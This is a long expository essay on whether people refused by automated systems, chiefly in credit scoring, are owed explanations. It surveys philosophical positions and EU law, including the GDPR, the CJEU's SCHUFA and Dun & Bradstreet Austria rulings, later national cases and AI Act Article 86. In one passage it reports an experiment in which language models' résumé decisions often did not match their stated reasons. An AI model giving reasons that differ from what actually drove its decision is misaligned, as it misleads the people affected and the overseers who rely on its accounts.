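They also argue that for some black boxes no explanation like Mary's exists. An image classifier might base its decision on a quantity such as x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³, where each x is the colour of a pixel. That quantity doesn't correspond to any belief a person could have. A simpler model might approximate it, but nobody could be sure the approximation gives the real reason.

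Both arguments show that somebody needs to know about the design, but not that the applicant does. Crash investigators and regulators can use such information, while a refused borrower would learn very little from a diagram of the network. If no person could state the reasons for the model's decision, the borrower has a better argument for asking the lender not to use the model than for asking to see how it works.

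### Vredenburgh's case for a right

Asking more of people can also remove a double standard. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) extends the duty to explain to decisions by officials as well as by algorithms. Vredenburgh compares people facing opaque institutions to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge. In one of her real cases, Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary computer model to decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

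For Vredenburgh, a right limits what decision makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and cost no more than everyone could reasonably accept. Her argument is that a right to explanation meets these conditions:

1. People have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes.
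2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control goods such as credit.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. The cost is tolerable.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is more doubtful, and Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The employers used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, so he may have needed only evidence. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer, and that someone without legal knowledge can't tell whether a "red" score is a good reason to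 reject an applicant unless the employer says why it considers the score relevant. This is fair, but it also shows how much Behm depended on expert help. Krishnan could argue that free legal advice and regular audits would protect such applicants at least as well.

Vredenburgh's explanations differ from most of those computer scientists produce. To influence a rule or challenge a decision, people need what she calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it. To plan, they need a causal explanation of what generally brings about the result the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. This differs from a counterfactual about the model, which might show that an applicant would do better by keeping an old phone number, even though keeping it does not help people repay.

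She doesn't think people usually need details of their own case, and an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments supports her view. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six. The program would assume that the worker earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including fortnights with no income and an entitlement to benefits, and could then wrongly demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had produced their particular notice.

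The fourth step raises a dilemma. Short explanations may leave out what matters, most people can't follow detailed ones, and tailoring each explanation to its reader would cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts, much as caseworkers help people with welfare claims. Experts who see many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant could. Providing experts would be expensive for a lender that refuses thousands of people a month, but she points out that much of their expertise concerns how the institution works, so one expert can use it for many people. For decisions with lower stakes, she would let an AI system explain the decision.

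Some models are too complex to describe accurately even in general terms. Vredenburgh would forbid using such a model to distribute harms or entitlements when the stakes are high and people have no chance to learn how to satisfy its rules. She treats credit as an entitlement but a single job as a benefit, for which a more abstract explanation is enough. Her position on lending could therefore be almost as strict as Rudin's.

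Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, conclude that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to Huang and Grote, such critics complain that the right would require more transparency than public policy, service industries or even good science now provides. Vredenburgh can reply that the law already requires reasons for some dismissals in the UK and for credit refusals in the United States, and that the institutions have coped. Others accept the right but think self-advocacy is too narrow a basis for it. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* starts from the idea that the public must be able to know about and challenge any power that governs it. On that view, a lender or government agency might owe an explanation even to people it has never refused.

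### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Müller observed that a customer who asks why the bank refused her wants reasons, not causes. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) turns this into a proposal about what lenders owe. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but she has to defend it with experiments.

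Similarly, the parties to a court case expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not an account of her brain activity or mood. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't justify her ruling merely by saying that the expert thought so. Górski argues that a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a credit score.

The difference is clear in the case of the invented lender's applicant, who has one missed payment and a debt of €12,000. "Your missed payment lowered your score by 14 points" is an explanation. It may be true, but it doesn't say why a missed payment should count against her. A justification might run like this:

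- EU consumer credit law allows lenders to consider a person's financial circumstances if the information is accurate, relevant, and necessary and proportionate for the loan.
- The applicant missed a payment on a similar loan last year.
- Among past customers with similar incomes and debts, those who had missed a payment failed to repay more often.
- The lender refuses everyone at that level of risk for a loan of this size.

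She can dispute each of these points. She may have withheld the payment because the bill was wrong, the amount may have been too small to be relevant to this loan, or the lender may have approved other people with the same record.

"Your postcode lowered your score by 14 points" would be just as good an explanation as the one about the missed payment. The lender would find that deduction much harder to justify, because it would have to say what her postcode reveals about her finances that her income and debts do not. St George's could have given applicants an accurate and complete explanation by telling them exactly how many points they lost because of their surnames.

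Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a lender can formally satisfy a transparency rule while the customer learns nothing she can use. He cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The studies are decent evidence against those methods, but he hasn't tested whether consumers would do better with justifications.

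A justification can also misrepresent how a decision was made, a problem Górski doesn't fully deal with. A lender could write a persuasive letter about missed payments when its model had relied on postcode. Human deciders do this too, as Zerilli and colleagues point out, but a judge's reasons are public, and a higher court can overturn a ruling if they don't support it. A refused applicant usually has no comparable protection. Górski suggests that language models might draft the justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a set of logical rules to limit false statements. But in Roy and colleagues' experiment with résumés, the models' decisions often didn't match their stated reasons, which suggests that drafted justifications could be seriously misleading. A justification is honest only if the factors it cites are the ones that counted, so the lender still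 needs an accurate technical explanation, even if the applicant never sees it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lender has to justify each decision or only its system. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, argue that if a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree and the institution uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. On this view, when the bank refuses everyone with an 87% chance of repaying, an applicant who would have repaid has no complaint as long as the threshold is defensible. Górski would still require the bank to give the applicant reasons that connect the rule to her circumstances.

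### What each position asks of a lender

London writes only about medicine, so his row extends his argument to lending.

| Position | What the lender should provide | May it use a black box? |
|---|---|---|
| London | Test results showing that the model predicts better than the alternatives | Yes, for the task on which it tested the model |
| Krishnan | Whatever achieves the aim in question, such as checks for discrimination | Yes, if other safeguards work |
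| Zerilli and colleagues | The few factors that mattered most, as a good loan officer would give them | Yes |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Details of the design as well, where the cost is reasonable | Yes, if the benefit is large enough |
| Vredenburgh | The rules, the reasons for them, what helps people repay, and free expert help | Not if applicants can't learn how to satisfy its rules |
| Górski | A factual and legal case for the refusal that the applicant can dispute | Yes, if staff can justify its decisions |

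Several of these disagreements are about facts. London's argument depends on black boxes being more accurate, and Vredenburgh's depends on general descriptions of complex models being close enough to the truth. Hill's depends on AI systems being less predictable than people, which researchers could test by giving the same applications to models and loan officers. Researchers could also test whether audits catch the mistakes that explanations are supposed to reveal, and whether ordinary people can use explanations.

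Evidence can't settle other disagreements, including whether credit is an entitlement, how many extra bad loans would be acceptable in exchange for a model people can understand, and whether someone refused by mistake by a good system deserves an explanation of that decision.

Vredenburgh's right to an explanation depends more on whether explanations help people than the word "right" suggests. She defends it because people need explanations to plan and to correct mistakes, and she admits that an explanation can't help someone overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal. If experiments showed that explanations rarely help even people who can appeal and have an expert's help, her argument would support a right to the appeal and the expert, but would give little support to a right to the explanation itself. Such a result would not change the mind of someone who thinks people deserve reasons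 as a matter of respect.

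## The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR

For years, it was unclear whether the GDPR required companies such as lenders to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Scholars began to argue about this in 2016, the year the EU adopted the regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the main point only in February 2025. The dispute lasted so long partly because three parts of the regulation are relevant, and the word "explanation" appears only in the part that isn't binding.

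### The articles and the recital

Article 22 restricts automated decisions themselves. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended it beyond the courts.

Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). The person must at least be able to have a human intervene, express their point of view, and contest the decision, but Article 22(3)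 does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a controller, the organisation that decides how to use personal data, to tell people whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. "At least in those cases", it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, Article 14 when it gets them from somewhere else, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks.

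Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

### Four readings of the same words

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, posted in 2016 and published the next year, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, claimed that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. They wrote largely for computer scientists and spent little time on the legal basis. Their strongest argument rests on the word "meaningful" in the regulation. Someone who learns only that her bank uses a neural network learns nothing useful about the network's logic. Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation must at least show how the features relate to the prediction, for instance which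 of them count most.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who later helped propose counterfactual explanations, disagreed. They and the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of a system from explanations of a specific decision, which roughly correspond to global and local explanations. The invented lender would explain its system by telling all applicants which features it scores. It would explain a decision by telling one applicant how her debt and missed payment lowered her score to 48.

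They also separated explanations that come before a decision from those that come after it. Before the decision, a lender can only explain the system, because it has no decision to explain yet. From there they argued as follows:

1. Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among the safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted one there, but the final text has it only in the recital, so lawmakers probably left it out of the article on purpose.
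2. Controllers owe the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they obtain the data, which is normally before any decision. It can therefore only be about the system.
3. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it has the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged" consequences lie in the future. It should therefore cover the same information.

"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that the GDPR gives people only a right to be informed about the decision-making system. It recommended that lawmakers add a right to explanation, as the EU later did in the AI Act for certain high-risk systems.

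Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 grant the right in substance, even though they don't use the word "explanation". On their reading, the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and has to help that person use other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated so neatly from explaining its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who fully understands the model and knows the input also knows why it produced that output.

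This is true of the invented lender, since anyone with its formula and the applicant's three figures can calculate her score. It is less convincing if the lender gives only a short summary of its logic, because a statement that income and debt matter most would not tell her why she fell short. Their point about usefulness is stronger, because it's hard to see how anyone could contest a decision using information that isn't about that decision.

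In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much even if it existed. Article 22 covers few decisions, and an explanation given to one person can't show that a model treats a whole group badly. Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to pursue their rights individually. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a legal right gives people the impression of control but no real control. They had more hope for duties that don't depend on individuals complaining, such as requiring companies to assess a system's risks before using it.

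Europe's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, but both sides of the dispute could quote them. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the CJEU's judges, cites two passages from the guidelines in his *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* opinion. According to one, the information should be full enough for a person to understand the reasons for the decision. The other recommends "general information" on the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", which sounds more like an explanation of the system.

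### SCHUFA: who has made the decision?

Before ruling on what an explanation must contain, the CJEU had to deal with companies that denied making any decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret. It also maintained that the lender had made the decision.

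If SCHUFA was right, she could end up with no explanation. The agency would not have to give her one under Article 15(1)(h), even though it knew how it had calculated the score. The lender might have to, but it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the CJEU, which ruled on 7 December 2023. According to a law journal's note on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Court held that an agency's automated calculation of how likely someone is to pay can fall under Article 22(1) if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score would meet this condition. The agency then has to comply with Article 22 itself and can't send the person to the lender for an explanation.

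The Court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. But the judgment did not determine how much a person can learn under Article 15(1)(h), as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes in a briefing.

### The 10-euro phone contract

That question arose in a case from Vienna, in which a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. She is identified only as CK in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode. The agency had found her credit standing too poor.

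CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law by not telling CK enough to understand how it had calculated her score. The agency had given her the score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

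That ruling became final, but CK still didn't get her explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, turned her down because it thought the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court noticed that the score the agency had given CK showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The court saw clear signs that the agency had told her something untrue, and it worried that a right to information would be worthless if companies could give false information undetected.

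The court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because a formula often groups people into bands. If everyone aged 25 to 34 received the same number of points, CK would need to know the band's limits to check that the agency had put her in the right one. With all four items, she could have calculated her own score.

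Even a formula that gave the right result for CK wouldn't prove that the agency had used it, because the agency could have made it up afterwards. The expert therefore wanted the agency to disclose a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour's account of the expert's report, the list would cover at least 25 comparable people, without hiding their identities, so that CK could test the formula on them too.

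The expert's plan would have let CK verify the explanation almost completely, but it would also have exposed the agency's formula and other customers' data. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU about the scope of Article 15(1)(h) and how to handle the confidential information. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA.

### A "genuine right to an explanation"

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian has one for "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish words put more stress on importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version has a word for "procedure" and the Polish has one for "principles". The Court combined the two, so the person can learn about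 the procedure and principles by which the controller used her data to reach a result.

The judges then considered the purpose of the article. People have the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and the CJEU reasoned that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It cited recital 71 in support and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached in her case.

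The Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply by just sending her a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated to explain.

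As an example for a credit profile, the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender might write: "We used your income, your debt and your payment record. With a debt of €8,000 instead of €12,000, you would have qualified."

That letter would be true but would leave out most of the formula, and it is debatable whether it describes the "procedure and principles". The judges wrote only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, so a company that sends nothing else risks having a court find it insufficient.

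The words "actually applied" may matter more than the example. If a company explains its black box with a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons for a decision about a particular person, it has not told her about the procedure it actually applied. The CJEU didn't discuss surrogates or any other technical method, but a company that uses a surrogate would be wise to check its fidelity to the black box.

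### What CK could check

Richard de la Tour had wanted to give CK more information. He thought it had to be complete enough for her to verify it and to confirm that the method and criteria led to the result. He would also have required the agency to describe how it weighted its criteria. But he saw no duty to disclose the algorithm itself, since people without technical training could not understand it.

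The CJEU adopted his phrase about a genuine right but not his requirement that people be able to verify the explanation. It addressed accuracy more narrowly. CK can check whether the agency has the right data about her because Article 15 separately gives her access to it. She can also demand the profile the agency sent to the phone company if the agency never showed it to her, because a profile of her is itself personal data. If that profile differed from the favourable one she received, the agency must explain how it arrived at the one it sent.

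These rights would probably expose a contradiction as obvious as the one in CK's case, but they offer less protection against a plausible false explanation. If the agency told her that her payment history had lowered her score when the real cause was her address, her file would not reveal that the explanation was false. The expert's list was meant to detect such explanations, but the Court did not require the agency to give it to her.

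The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds to the uncertainty. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, but according to the press release she must also understand "how they have been used". The press release's wording would make it easier to demand the weights, but it isn't binding.

### Who was right

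Selbst and Powles came closest to the CJEU's view. Richard de la Tour cites them for the idea that one should judge information by what it enables the person to do, and the court reasoned similarly. Goodman and Flaxman were right that the regulation contained a right to explanation, but the duty is lighter than many of their readers probably feared, since a company doesn't have to make its whole model understandable.

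Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were wrong on the main point, because the right covers the result as well as the system, and people can use it after the decision. They were correct that recital 71 is not binding and that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation. The Court found the right in Article 15 and used the recital only to interpret it. They were also correct that the right would cover a limited set of decisions. The Court suggested only one kind of explanation that might be enough, and it resembles one that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Russell, although they believed the law did not require it.

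Edwards and Veale's doubt concerned what people would get out of the right, so no judgment could prove them wrong. CK's experience supports them. Her case concerned a contract worth 120 euros a year. She won a final ruling in 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU could only send the case back to Vienna with instructions. Her persistence did clarify the law for everyone else, which is a reason not to judge the right only by what it did for her. Soon after the CJEU's ruling, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) questioned in *Explaining credit scores* whether it makes scoring more transparent.

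### Trade secrets

A 2016 EU directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A scoring formula can easily qualify. According to the Vienna court, Austria's Supreme Court and most Austrian legal scholars treat such algorithms as trade secrets. Austrian law also denied people access to their data, as a rule, if access would endanger a company's business secrets.

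The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a country can't decide in advance how every conflict between access and secrecy should end. The recitals already contain the principle that protecting secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information. The Court set out a procedure instead:

1. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court.
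2. The authority or court weighs the person's rights against the interests of the company or the other people.
3. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the information or only part of it.

This partly overcomes deliberate secrecy, a problem that explanation methods can't solve. An authority with access to the formula could check whether the company's explanation is true, even if the person never sees the formula. But as the Vienna court had already pointed out, if only the judge sees the evidence, the person can't test it herself and has to rely on the judge to find any mistakes.

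Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since companies don't have to disclose their algorithms. Arthur Cox's advice to companies follows the same logic. A company that is ready with a simple explanation of its process and the data it used can hope to avoid handing over anything technical. This gives companies a good reason to explain themselves, but also a reason to offer the least revealing explanation that a court will accept.

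### The Austrian follow-up

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority reacted with a letter to the credit agencies' trade association (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It concluded that the standard was now high. It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the explanation had to deal with the individual's own case. It also reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

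On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the judgment to another complaint, which a man had filed in December 2018. *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), the court's earlier order suspending his case, sets out the agency's defence. The agency denied making automated decisions and argued that any choice of payment methods based on its scores had not seriously harmed him. It disclosed a past rating of 2.02 and told the court that income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most. It also gave young people higher ratings, meaning worse ones, because it assumed they were more likely to default. It treated any further detail about the weights as a business secret.

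According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court rejected the secrecy claim because the agency had not shown which information was secret. The agency had also failed to submit that information for the court to weigh, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied. The man had waited almost six and a half years. The case shows the CJEU's procedure working as intended, since the agency could not rely on secrecy without letting a judge review the information.

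His rating indicated very good credit, however, and Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made it harder for people in his position to win. Its decision of 11 June 2026 concerned a customer whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found it sufficient that a negative score could have led the company to automatically refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling, holding that Article 15(1)(h) applies only if an automated decision was actually made and had legal effects for the person or affected him in a similarly significant way.

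This is a fairly strict reading of a provision that requires information "at least" in cases under Article 22. It fits CK's case, because the phone company refused her. But under this reading, someone who wants to understand a worrying score before applying for a mortgage would have to wait until a lender had turned her down.

PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a related case that the court decided on the same day. A man had asked for the general statistics an agency had used to calculate his credit score. The judges held that the score is personal data but that general economic statistics are not, even if an agency uses them to score a particular person. He therefore couldn't get them through the ordinary right to see his data. The judges left open whether the agency might have to disclose them as part of the logic involved.

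### What the CJEU left undecided

German courts disagree about much of what remains unsettled, but people seeking an explanation of how their data was weighted have had success. The regional court in Bayreuth, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a credit agency must explain which data affected the score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrets don't prevent this. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case reached a similar view in November 2025. It found that SCHUFA had to give a consumer with a score of 85.96% an individual account of the factors and weights behind it.

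Even a full account of a score may not explain a refusal. Suppose the invented lender bought its scores from an agency. The agency could tell the applicant that her score would have been 60 instead of 48 if her debt had been €8,000, but only the lender knows that 60 is enough. The CJEU described the agency's duty in terms of a result "such as a credit profile", and CK's case was against the agency, not the phone company. The court did not have to decide who should tell CK how close she came to getting the contract.

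It also hasn't defined "draws strongly". In a preliminary notice in January 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg took the narrow view that an agency does not make an automated decision by merely producing a score or passing it on (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026). On this view, Article 22 applies only if the decision takes legal effect directly, without someone else stepping in and taking responsibility for it. A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. The European guidelines require the employee's involvement to be more than "a token review", but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was.

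In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg placed the burden of proving an unlawful automated decision on the person affected (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It did not require the credit agency to help, because an agency can't see how its customers use the scores either. Someone who wants to challenge a score may therefore need to find out how the lender made its decision before she can show that Article 22 applied.

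## What EU law requires now and how it is enforced

Two newer EU laws make it harder for a lender to avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee approve it. One is a 2023 consumer credit directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. The other is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. However, many people may not be able to use that right yet.

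### Three rights to an explanation

| Right | What triggers it | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which may be a credit agency if a lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result |
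| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

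For a refused borrower, the credit directive is probably the most useful of these. Suppose the invented lender's program gives the applicant her score of 48, and an employee looks at the score and her file before refusing her. Under the GDPR, she may have to show that the employee accepted the result without really reviewing it, while the directive requires only that the assessment involved automated processing of her data. She can also give the lender her view and ask it to review both the assessment and the refusal.

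The directive puts the duty to explain on the lender, which knows its own threshold. That helps with a problem the CJEU left open in CK's case, where the agency had to explain its score but only the phone company knew what score it required. A lender that buys scores will now need to learn enough from the agency to explain them. The directive probably would not help CK, since an ordinary monthly phone contract is not consumer credit.

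As Górski points out, Article 18(8) refers to the "logic" and "significance" of the processing, as the GDPR does, so courts will probably read these terms in light of the CJEU's judgment. The duty to explain the risks of automated processing is new. A lender that took it seriously might tell applicants how often its model is wrong about people like them. A directive takes effect through each country's own laws, so the details and penalties may vary.

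Article 86 of the AI Act extends well beyond credit to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, mentions systems used in hiring, schools, policing, immigration and the courts, as well as those that control access to essential services.

Suppose a program ranks 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications and picks six people to interview. An applicant ranked 150th could argue that the program alone rejected her, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply. That argument would not work for someone ranked 25th, whose application the recruiter read and turned down, but she could still use Article 86 of the AI Act if the recruiter based the decision on the ranking.

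Article 86 is less clear about what she would learn. It requires the employer to explain "the main elements of the decision taken" but does not mention the logic of the model. The employer might tell her that the ranking got her onto the shortlist and that the recruiter then preferred people with sales experience. That would be a fair account of the recruiter's choice, but it would not explain why the program put her 25th rather than fifth. A court would have to decide whether the reasons for the ranking are also main elements of the decision.

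Article 86 also applies only when a decision involves an AI system, a limit the GDPR does not have. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the admissions program at St George's, which Franglen adjusted by hand, would probably not count as an AI system.

### How Article 86 gives way to other rights

Under Article 86(3), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. If a program refuses someone without human involvement, the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation, so Article 86 does not apply. If a bank employee refuses her a consumer loan after looking at a score, the credit directive entitles her to one. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all.

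That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but the words "to the extent" are open to dispute. Suppose the GDPR requires a credit agency to explain a customer's score to her, but requires no explanation from the company that refused her, because one of its employees made the decision. She could argue that no other EU law entitles her to an explanation from the company, so Article 86 still requires it to explain how it used the score.

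Lawmakers added Article 86 late in the drafting of the Act. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes it but predicts that its practical effect will be limited, because it is secondary to the GDPR's right and covers only high-risk systems. That assessment is reasonable for credit. But Article 86 could matter a good deal in hiring and education, where people often make decisions using a program's output and no equivalent of the credit directive exists.

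### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

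It is easy to assume that Article 86 moved too, since it concerns high-risk systems. The amended Article 113, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full, points the other way:

1. The AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless Article 113 makes an exception.
2. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III.
3. Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, and none of the other exceptions covers that chapter.

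Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. But two other provisions may leave it with little effect for now.

The EU postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

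Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed date of December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system, and the exemption is from "this Regulation" as a whole. Read literally, it exempts employers from Article 86 for every screening program now in use, and the exemption could last indefinitely if the program never changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends by August 2030.

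A rejected applicant could reply that this was not the purpose of the grace period. Recital 39 of the amending regulation describes the period as time for providers, the companies that develop the systems, and discusses certification and the sale of further units. But it also refers to putting systems into service "without any additional obligations", which supports the employer's position. The literal reading looks stronger, so anyone relying on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute over whether it applies.

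Even an employer that wanted to comply would lack support, because the duties that would help it have been postponed, including the supplier's duty to provide the information needed to interpret a system's output. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them has also been postponed, and people who don't know a system was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation. According to the FPF timeline, several countries have yet to appoint the authorities meant to supervise such systems.

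### Drivers against Uber and Ola

The GDPR has a longer record of enforcement, and some of its most important cases come from ride-hailing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions that Uber had to explain. Ola had to explain, among other things, how it used a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court rejected the companies' trade secrecy arguments.

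These rulings set a useful standard for human review by assessing what the reviewers had actually contributed. They also put pressure on the company to prove that contribution. This is fairer than the Nuremberg court's approach, which left the burden of proof with the person affected, because a driver cannot know what happened inside Uber's office.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar conduct. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to a complaint that a French human rights group brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

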